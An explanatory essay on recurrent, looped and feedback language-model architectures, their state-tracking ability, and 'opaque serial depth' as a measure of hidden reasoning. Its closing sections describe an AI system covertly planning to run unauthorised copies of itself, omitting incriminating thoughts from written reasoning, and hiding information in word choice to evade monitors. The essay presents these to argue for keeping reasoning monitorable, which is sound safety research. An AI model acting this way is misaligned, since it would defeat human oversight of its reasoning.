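Chung and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 tokens and tested them on up to 1,000. The table shows the longest sequences on which two-layer models stayed at least 90% accurate. Each figure is the best result from three training runs and several settings. Parity means tracking whether a count is odd or even.

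| Model | Type | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Order of three objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mamba | Affine | 60 | 60 | Not learned |
| Mamba-3 | Affine | 300 | 100 | 60 |
| Mamba with negative eigenvalues | Affine | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | Affine | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Network with gates set by the token | Affine | 700 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Network with tanh | State-dependent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
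| Network with gates set by token and state | State-dependent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both state-dependent models in the table reached 1,000 tokens in every run, whether they had one layer or two. Results for most affine models that got past the training length varied between runs. For example, when tracking the order of three objects, the network with gates set by the token reached 1,000 tokens in its best run but averaged 467 over three runs. State dependence doesn't guarantee success, since a one-layer tanh network with a more restricted update matrix failed to learn to count modulo 6.

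The perfect scores on parity don't show that affine models can correct errors. Each change of parity can reverse the direction of an error, and with only two states to distinguish, a small error doesn't matter. In the task of tracking the order of three objects, the researchers measured how far the states representing the same arrangement had spread, relative to the gap between arrangements. The point at which the spread reached half the gap predicted the longest sequence a model could handle, with a correlation of 0.87 on a logarithmic scale.

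This is compatible with the reliable DeltaNet runs that Siems and colleagues report. Those sessions were twice as long as the ones in training, not 17 times as long, and print statements gave the model new information about the correct arrangement along the way. For much longer sequences without such information, a state-dependent update seems safer. It slows training, although the iterative method of Danieli and colleagues reduces the slowdown.

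### How much more data transformers need

Ebrahimi and colleagues asked how many examples a model needs to learn state tracking on new sequences of the lengths it trained on, whereas many comparisons test models on longer sequences. Their main task was to add numbers modulo m, keeping only the remainder after division by m. For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set that worked, which took more than 200,000 training runs across all settings. They compared a six-layer transformer with single-layer recurrent models, including the LSTM, an older state-dependent design.

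When training gave only the final answer, the transformer needed 549 examples to learn parity on sequences of up to 10 tokens, and the LSTM needed 21. With up to 20 tokens, the LSTM needed 64, while the transformer didn't learn the task even from the largest training set available.

Recurrent models gain because they can use one update rule at every length. To measure this, Ebrahimi and colleagues calculated a sharing factor:

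`κ = examples needed by separate models, one per length / examples needed by one model for all lengths`

A value well above 1 means that examples of one length help with the others. The recurrent models had such values when training supplied only the final answer or the correct running total at each token. The transformer's values were around 1 or lower in every format. The lowest was 0.28, which means that one model for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as the separate models combined. Mamba did only slightly better than the transformer in two of the three formats. The pattern was the same when the task was to combine rearrangements of five objects.

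These experiments used small models trained from scratch on a single task, so the ratios don't carry over to large language models. Siems and colleagues did test a pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, by fine-tuning it on Python sessions with 64 commands. Its accuracy on simple swaps fell as the print statements became less frequent, and it didn't learn the task when the commands rearranged all five variables at once.

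### Writing the steps down

A transformer can avoid the limit on its depth by writing intermediate results as text, since each written token passes through all the layers again. For the program with three swaps, it could write the five values after each line:

```
2 1 0 3 4
2 1 4 3 0
1 2 4 3 0
```

To produce each new line, the model only has to look up the previous arrangement and the next swap, which attention does well. But the model must write at least one step per change, and it must still be able to read the latest arrangement.

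Ebrahimi and colleagues' results suggest that reading the steps back matters more to a transformer than seeing correct intermediate answers in training. In one format, the model wrote the running totals after the input and could read them again. In the other, it had to give the running total at each input token and could not use its earlier answers. For addition modulo 5 with up to 20 numbers, the transformer needed about 1,700 examples when it could read its earlier steps and about 2 million when it could not.

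Recurrent models showed the opposite pattern. For parity with up to 30 tokens, the LSTM needed two examples when it gave the running total at each token, but 37,100 when it wrote the totals afterwards. Writing the totals afterwards makes this a memory task, because the model has to recall the whole input.

Written steps didn't teach the transformer a method that worked on longer sequences. On sequences twice as long as those in training, its accuracy was close to guessing in all formats. Its GPT-2 design may have contributed, because it uses a separate learned vector for each position, and the vectors for the later positions had never been trained.

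A hybrid might need fewer written steps, or none. Steifer (2026) proves this in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* for a task in which a model reads n bits and then a position j. The model must answer yes if either bit j is 1 or the number of ones is odd, but not both. For the bits 1011 and position 2, the answer is yes because bit 2 is 0 and the number of ones is odd.

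- A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can answer without writing any steps. Its vectors need to widen only with the logarithm of the input's length.
- A model with attention alone and a fixed number of layers needs a scratchpad, the text of its written steps, that grows at least as fast as some power of the input's length.
- A model with Gated DeltaNet alone needs a state of at least n − 1 bits. With a smaller state it fails however much it writes, because it has lost some of the bits before it sees the position.

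Steifer's proof uses a proven theorem, that fixed-depth circuits of polynomial size can't compute parity if their gates can't count, so it doesn't depend on the unproven claim that TC0 ≠ NC1. But it assumes that a model stores every number in a fixed number of bits, however long the text is. Other constructions let the numbers that encode positions grow with the text, and in these a fixed-depth transformer can compute parity without a scratchpad.

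The practical saving is unknown because the theorem doesn't give a value for the exponent. If it were 0.1, an input of a million tokens would require only about four written tokens, up to a constant factor. The result, which comes from a preprint, also doesn't show that training would find the hybrid solution. The layers in the proof, like those in Qwen3-Next, have no negative eigenvalues, so Steifer presents each bit as two tokens to make parity possible. With negative eigenvalues, one token per bit would be enough.

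### From swap programs to real code

Merrill and colleagues argue that being able to express more tasks should also help a model with ordinary text. They treat language modelling as a large collection of small tasks, which a model learns one after another as it sees enough examples of each. A design that can express more of these tasks can learn a larger share of them from the same text, so it should need less data to reach a given loss. Their small hybrids did need less data than transformers.

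But state tracking may not be the cause. The swap tests require negative eigenvalues, yet removing them hardly changed the hybrids' loss. Perhaps long chains of changes are too rare in ordinary text to affect the average loss.

State tracking should help most with code, yet Olmo Hybrid scored below Olmo 3 on code after pretraining and only slightly above it at the end. On LBPP, a set of programming problems not used in developing Olmo 3, it scored 2.9 against 6.3 after pretraining and still trailed at the end, with 16.8 against 17.7. These tests involve writing programs, which seldom requires following hundreds of changes to the same variables, so the results are weak evidence against the theory. Having models predict what a program will print would test the theory more directly.

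Siems and colleagues also point out that a reader of real code often can't see every change. A program may swap two variables only if a random number is below 0.5, or the swap may depend on a file that isn't in the prompt. The model then has to keep track of how likely each arrangement of values is, and rule some out when the program prints a value.

Suppose a program swaps b and c with probability 1/2 and then prints b, which hasn't changed. Then c hasn't changed either, so the probability that c still holds its old value should return to 1. In the analysis by Siems and colleagues, an affine layer can set the entry for b to 1 because b was printed, but it can't rescale the entry for c, which stays at 1/2. Each repetition halves the entry for c again, and in a common 16-bit number format it becomes zero after 25 repetitions.

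This applies to two natural ways of storing the probabilities and doesn't rule out every affine design. A nonlinear update could avoid the problem by rescaling the entries after each printout. Programs that regularly print all their variables also avoid it, because each printout restores the printed variable's entry.

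## Restricting hidden reasoning carried from token to token

Information in a transformer never moves down to a lower layer, so each new token starts again at the first layer, and only written text can bring a finished result back there. The model trained in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, so each token can convey at most 16.6 bits. The top-layer vector from which the model picks the token has 1,536 numbers, or 24,576 bits if each number takes 16 bits. A standard transformer discards this vector after picking the token. Latent recurrence feeds it, or a similar vector, back into the model's layers, so an unfinished calculation doesn't have to fit into words. Forbidding latent recurrence keeps long reasoning in readable text, but the model loses whatever capability the hidden channel would have added.

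### Looping within a token and feeding back between tokens

Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, repeat layers before they produce a token. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) describes the general form, in which a few opening layers process the token, a block of layers runs several times on its own output, and a few closing layers predict the next token. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model repeats its whole stack of layers. More loops allow more hidden steps per token, but the chain of hidden steps normally ends when the model writes the token.

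Feedback between tokens passes a vector from each token into the computation for the next, so the chain can grow for as long as the model generates. Designs differ in what they feed back. Coconut feeds back the top-layer vector instead of a token, so the model writes nothing while it does this. The full-bandwidth transformer still writes every token and combines it with the vector fed back. The Latent Recurrent Transformer (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) reuses a vector from a high layer of the previous token.

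Whether a looped model also has feedback depends on which KV cache entries each loop can read. If each loop reads only entries from the same loop at earlier tokens, the hidden chain stays bounded. Some looped designs save memory by sharing entries between loops. An early loop can then read what a late loop computed for an earlier token, and according to Sheffield and colleagues, the longest possible hidden chain again grows with the number of tokens.

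### Counting hidden steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced opaque serial depth in March 2026 to measure how long a chain of hidden reasoning can get. To define it, they draw the computation as a graph of simple operations, each taking at most two numbers, and mark the points where a person can read the result. The depth is the longest path between readable points in the shallowest graph of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that graph is usually infeasible, so they calculate upper bounds.

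The worked example is a network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output. ReLU counts as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums are added.

```
first layer:   multiply 1 + ReLU 1           = 2
second layer:  multiply 1 + add 2 + ReLU 1   = 4
output:        multiply 1 + add 2            = 3
longest path:                                  9
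```

If the network runs twice and the first output becomes the second input, the longest path has 18 steps. If the first output is a readable word, it divides the path in two, so the opaque depth stays at 9. If it is an arbitrary number, the opaque depth is 18, and after 1,000 runs it would be 9,000.

The calculated depth depends heavily on which points count as readable. In their version, published in a November 2026 paper for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Sheffield and colleagues decide this by how the model was built and trained. A text output counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, if developers added no new kinds of output, and if they didn't retrain the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. It still counts as readable after ordinary further training, even if that training garbles the reasoning.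 Developers can therefore calculate the depth before they train a model, but a low figure doesn't guarantee legible reasoning.

The two versions also count operations differently. Multiplying two activations by fixed weights, adding the products and applying ReLU counts as three steps in the Google DeepMind version and one in Redwood's. For Gemma 3 1B, the Google DeepMind version gives an upper bound on depth of 4,490, and Redwood's gives 1,954. Depths can therefore be compared only within one version.

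By Redwood's count, no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that if current trends in training computation and model shape continue, depth will grow by about 22% a year. Their approximate formula for a transformer with L layers, vectors of d entries and texts of S tokens is

`L × (4 log2 d + log2 S + 17)`

with the logarithms rounded up. For a model the size of Wang and colleagues', with texts of 8,192 tokens, this gives about 1,800 for one token. With feedback between tokens, a 420-token answer would have a depth of about 750,000.

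### Why Mamba-type recurrence adds little depth

Mamba's depth is well below the general bound for recurrent networks because its linear updates allow a shortcut. Suppose the first token changes the state S to `α₁S + U₁` and the second then multiplies the result by α₂ and adds U₂. Together they give

`α₂α₁ S + (α₂U₁ + U₂)`

which has the same form as a single update. A computer can therefore merge updates in pairs, like the swaps in the tracking tests, and combine 1,024 of them in ten rounds. DeltaNet multiplies the state by a matrix instead of a number, so each merge takes more steps, but the number of rounds is the same.

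Sheffield and colleagues therefore conclude that Mamba and DeltaNet raise opaque serial depth only moderately, even when the software runs them one token at a time. They still find it somewhat concerning that Kimi-K3, which uses Kimi Delta Attention, has significantly more depth per layer than ordinary transformers. A recurrent layer whose update is nonlinear in the state generally has no such exact shortcut.

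A developer who rules out latent recurrence can thus still use the recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid or Kimi Linear. Gated DeltaNet's ability to track long sequences of swaps doesn't depend on a long hidden chain in this sense. Whatever models lose when hidden reasoning is forbidden must come from giving up designs that feed back richer results.

### Continuous thoughts instead of written steps

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut and compared it with written reasoning. In Coconut, the model feeds vectors back to itself, and each one, called a continuous thought, can represent several possible next steps. Suppose a puzzle lists one-way links, including links from A to B and from A to C, and the model has to work out whether A leads to F. A written chain has to follow B or C first and may need to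 turn back, while a continuous thought can carry both options forward so that the model can explore them together (breadth-first search).

Coconut beat written reasoning on certain logic tasks that require a lot of search, and offered a better balance of accuracy and efficiency. Hao and colleagues don't claim that it is better in general. It suits arithmetic less well, because a step in a sum usually has one correct result, so the model gains little from keeping several options open.

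These results are also narrower than a test of what models lose when latent recurrence is forbidden. Coconut replaces text with vectors, while a developer free to use hidden reasoning could keep both. Hidden reasoning could therefore be useful even if it did worse than written reasoning on its own, and wins on search puzzles don't show that a model with both would do better on ordinary work. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a related method, CODI, which trains the hidden steps to match the internal vectors of a model that writes its reasoning. Such training may make hidden reasoning more efficient without making it better than the written reasoning it copies.

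### Why equal parameters are a poor match for looped models

A looped model might have two opening layers, a four-layer block that runs eight times, and two closing layers. Such a model stores the parameters of eight layers but does the computation of 36, so if it beats an eight-layer transformer, it does so with 4.5 times as much computation. It also needs more memory for earlier text. *WaveFront Decoding* notes that each loop normally keeps its own keys and values, which makes the KV cache as large as that of a 36-layer model.

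A fair comparison at equal computation would use a transformer with 36 different layers. It would have about 4.5 times as many layer parameters as the looped model, but roughly the same opaque serial depth. If the looped model outperforms the eight-layer transformer, that therefore mostly shows how much extra computation helps when parameters are scarce. It doesn't measure what a developer loses by forbidding loops, because the developer could build the deeper transformer instead. At equal computation, forbidding loops may mainly increase the memory needed for parameters.

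Loops matter more for readability when they make a model deeper than developers could make it with ordinary layers. Replacing a 120-layer model with two passes through 60 layers changes its depth very little, but doubling the number of passes in an otherwise unchanged model doubles its depth, which Redwood estimates is equivalent to three or four years of ordinary growth.

### The full-bandwidth transformer

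Wang and colleagues added feedback to transformers with 1 billion parameters and compared them with standard ones. For each new token, the model combines the token's vector e with the previous top-layer vector h:

`input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)`

W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The token determines how much of each entry of the transformed hidden vector enters the first layer. The feedback does not change the size of the KV cache, and in a test on one GPU it reduced generation speed only from 214.1 to 209.1 tokens per second.

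Training with feedback is harder because each token needs the finished vector of the one before it, and running the tokens one at a time would be far too slow. Instead, the model runs over the whole text without feedback, then runs again with the resulting vectors shifted by one token and fed in. Each extra pass lets information travel one more token through the feedback channel. On eight GPUs, a training step took 0.36 seconds with one pass, 0.75 with two and 1.13 with three.

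Both schedules used a single pass for three quarters of training to limit computation. One used two passes for 22% of training and three passes for 3%, which raised total computation by 28%. The other used three passes for the whole last quarter, which raised it by 50%.

The table shows scores after all the models had also trained on longer texts and on following instructions. Computation covers only the main training and is measured in billions of tokens processed once. MATH-500 contains competition math problems. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, and their scores are the estimated share of problems solved in at least one of three attempts.

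| | Standard, 200B tokens | Feedback, 200B | Standard, 400B | Feedback, 400B, cheaper | Feedback, 400B, more passes | Standard, 1,000B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computation | 200 | 256 | 400 | 512 | 600 | 1,000 |
| GSM8K | 62.9 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 71.0 | 70.7 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 42.4 | 45.6 | 46.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval | 37.2 | 45.1 | 44.9 | 47.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| MBPP | 38.6 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 41.4 | 41.9 |
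| Average | 45.3 | 49.6 | 50.0 | 51.1 | 51.9 | 52.4 |

With the same number of training tokens, feedback raised the average score by 4.3 points at 200 billion tokens and by 1.1 or 1.9 points at 400 billion. But the feedback models used more computation. Interpolating between the standard models on a logarithmic scale gives a rough estimate of what they would have scored with the same computation. By this estimate, feedback's lead shrinks to 2.6 points at 200 billion tokens and to 0.4 or 0.8 at 400 billion. These figures still slightly favor feedback, because its models also ran three passes in the later training stages while the standard models ran one.

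Leads of less than a point could easily be due to chance. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3 points on the 500 problems of MATH-500 alone. The 1,000-billion-token model also trained with a larger batch size, which makes the interpolation less certain.

The feedback models did better when they read the prompt twice, using vectors from the first reading in the second. The average score of the lower-compute model trained on 400 billion tokens rose to 52.4, matching the standard model trained on 1,000 billion. However, the second reading doubles the compute needed to process the prompt, and the standard models read it only once. In Arora and colleagues' tests of recall, a transformer gained 10 points from seeing the prompt twice. The right comparison would be a standard model with a repeated prompt, which Wang and colleagues don't report.

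Wang and colleagues report that their models match or approach standard transformers trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. If their models use the schedule that needs less computation, a standard model would need about 17% more training computation to match them (1.5 / 1.28 = 1.17). This is a reasonable first estimate of the extra training computation needed to make up for forbidding this kind of feedback at 1 billion parameters.

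### How far the estimate carries

The gain shrank when the amount of training doubled, and it may shrink further in larger runs. Wang and colleagues expect it to grow in larger models, because models with more layers have more processed information to feed back. They tested only one model size, so neither expectation has much support. Their runs are the largest pretraining experiments they know of in this line of work. No developer appears to have published a matched comparison of latent recurrence at frontier scale.

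Training may also require more compute. The schedule that used less compute produced a stable model with 200 billion tokens. With 400 billion, predictions became unstable when the team applied feedback for many more passes than in training, and fixing this required more three-pass training or a few four-pass batches. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) adds feedback to models that are already trained and uses six passes, adjusting the parameters through only the last two. Models trained with few passes did well at that number but got worse as additional passes brought the computation closer to the exact recurrence, which the model uses when it generates text.

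Part of the benefit may not require hidden reasoning. With feedback switched off during use, the 200-billion-token model still averaged 47.3, 2.0 points above the standard model, so nearly half of its lead came from training differently. This effect had almost disappeared at 400 billion tokens. Some of the gain could also come from better memory rather than longer reasoning, because most layers used 2,048-token windows and feedback provides another way to carry information past a window.

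The estimate may be too low, because Wang and colleagues added feedback to an ordinary transformer without changing its shape. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared language models at roughly equal computation per token and found that those with feedback did best with fewer layers in sequence and more capacity in parallel. A model designed around feedback might therefore gain more from it. However, the models in that comparison were trained on only about 1 billion tokens, and the recurrent ones had to process their training text in order.

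The experiments also provide little evidence about long hidden reasoning. Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct the KV cache of four answers, averaging 420 tokens, with a few parallel passes instead of regenerating the answers one token at a time. After three passes, the model's most likely next token was the same as in the original generation at 99.88% of positions. Three passes carry information through only two feedback steps, so the model seems to have made little use of longer chains. Its formal depth grows with every token, but it may have learned to use only a small part of that depth. A model trained to reason over hundreds of hidden steps could gain much more, and would be much harder to read.

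Forbidding feedback has advantages that benchmark scores don't measure. The current feedback design can't be combined with multi-token prediction, which speeds up generation by producing several tokens per step. Feedback also complicates reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This training often requires computing the probability of an answer that an older version of the model wrote. A standard transformer can do this in one parallel pass, but a model with feedback has to rebuild its hidden vectors token by token or approximate them.

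### Narrowing a hidden channel after training

DiffusionGemma, a Google model, allows a more direct test of what a hidden channel contributes. It starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block. Between revisions, it passes on the tokens and, for each position, an average of token vectors weighted by how likely the model considers each token. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that if these averaged vectors count as unreadable, the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. They assumed 48 revisions, but the model normally uses 12 to 16.

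The team then restricted the vectors to the eight most likely tokens at each position, or to tokens with a probability above 3%. Neither change lowered scores on tests of programming, mathematics and science. With the 3% limit, most of the remaining tokens either matched the model's final choice for that position or a nearby one, or had a similar meaning. If these vectors count as readable, the depth is only 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

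Here, restricting the hidden channel did not measurably reduce capability, even though the model hadn't trained with the restriction. But the design already builds the vectors from the model's guesses about tokens, which makes this result more likely. The full-bandwidth transformer feeds back its top-layer vector directly, with nothing to keep it close to any set of words. Engels and colleagues warn that other designs, or heavy training on results alone, could produce a much less readable channel.

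### Whether readable reasoning is worth the cost

The case for restricting hidden reasoning, despite what models lose, rests on tasks that need many steps in sequence. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of an AI system planning to run copies of itself inside a company without permission. A model with a long hidden chain could do this planning without writing it down, while a model with low opaque serial depth would have to do much of it in its written reasoning, where a person or another model could notice it. Tools for reading activations are not yet good enough to replace written reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues expect them to work less well on models that reason in vectors.

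A model with a hidden channel might keep writing out its reasoning but stop including its real plans. Developers often train against visible bad behaviour, which gives the model some incentive to leave out incriminating thoughts. If it can do only a few sequential steps of hidden reasoning, it can leave out only the reasoning that it doesn't need to write down. Restricting the hidden channel is therefore useful even if current models with feedback are easy to monitor.

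Written reasoning may be unfaithful even when a model has low opaque serial depth. The model can write a plausible explanation that differs from how it reached its answer, or hide information in its choice of words. Sheffield and colleagues discuss a check in which another program rewords the reasoning as the model produces it. If performance doesn't drop, the model probably doesn't depend on a hidden code. The evidence they cite is mixed. Rewording can moderately reduce performance in models not trained for it, but Anthropic found that training on reworded reasoning from Claude Mythos Preview worked about as well as training on the original.

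Unfaithful reasoning weakens the case for restricting hidden reasoning but doesn't remove it. A model can easily give a misleading explanation of a simple answer, because it can work out the answer in one pass. In a long calculation, it would have to carry forward the real intermediate results, and without latent recurrence it can only return them to the first layer as text. Hiding them in that text takes an additional skill that the model might not have.

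These effects are hard to tell apart in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. According to Sheffield and colleagues, its written reasoning is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier OpenAI models, and some reports suggest that the model uses loops. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Greater depth or differences in training could have contributed to the change, and OpenAI has not published an otherwise identical model without the suspected loops.

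Written reasoning is plausibly sufficient for capability. Wang and colleagues note that their feedback doesn't add sequential steps to a long answer, because the written tokens already provide them. It only lets more information pass between those steps. A standard model may be able to compensate by writing more, though its answers would be slower. In one set of tests on base models, feedback shortened the median solution to a MATH-500 problem only from 486 to 467 tokens, and it made HumanEval programs longer.

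Written reasoning might also still be enough for monitoring. Engels and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma's reasoning was about as useful to a monitor as Gemma 4's, despite DiffusionGemma's hidden channel. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes monitoring harder and suggest building monitors that read the hidden vectors directly. They don't report whether their models' written text became less informative once feedback was available.
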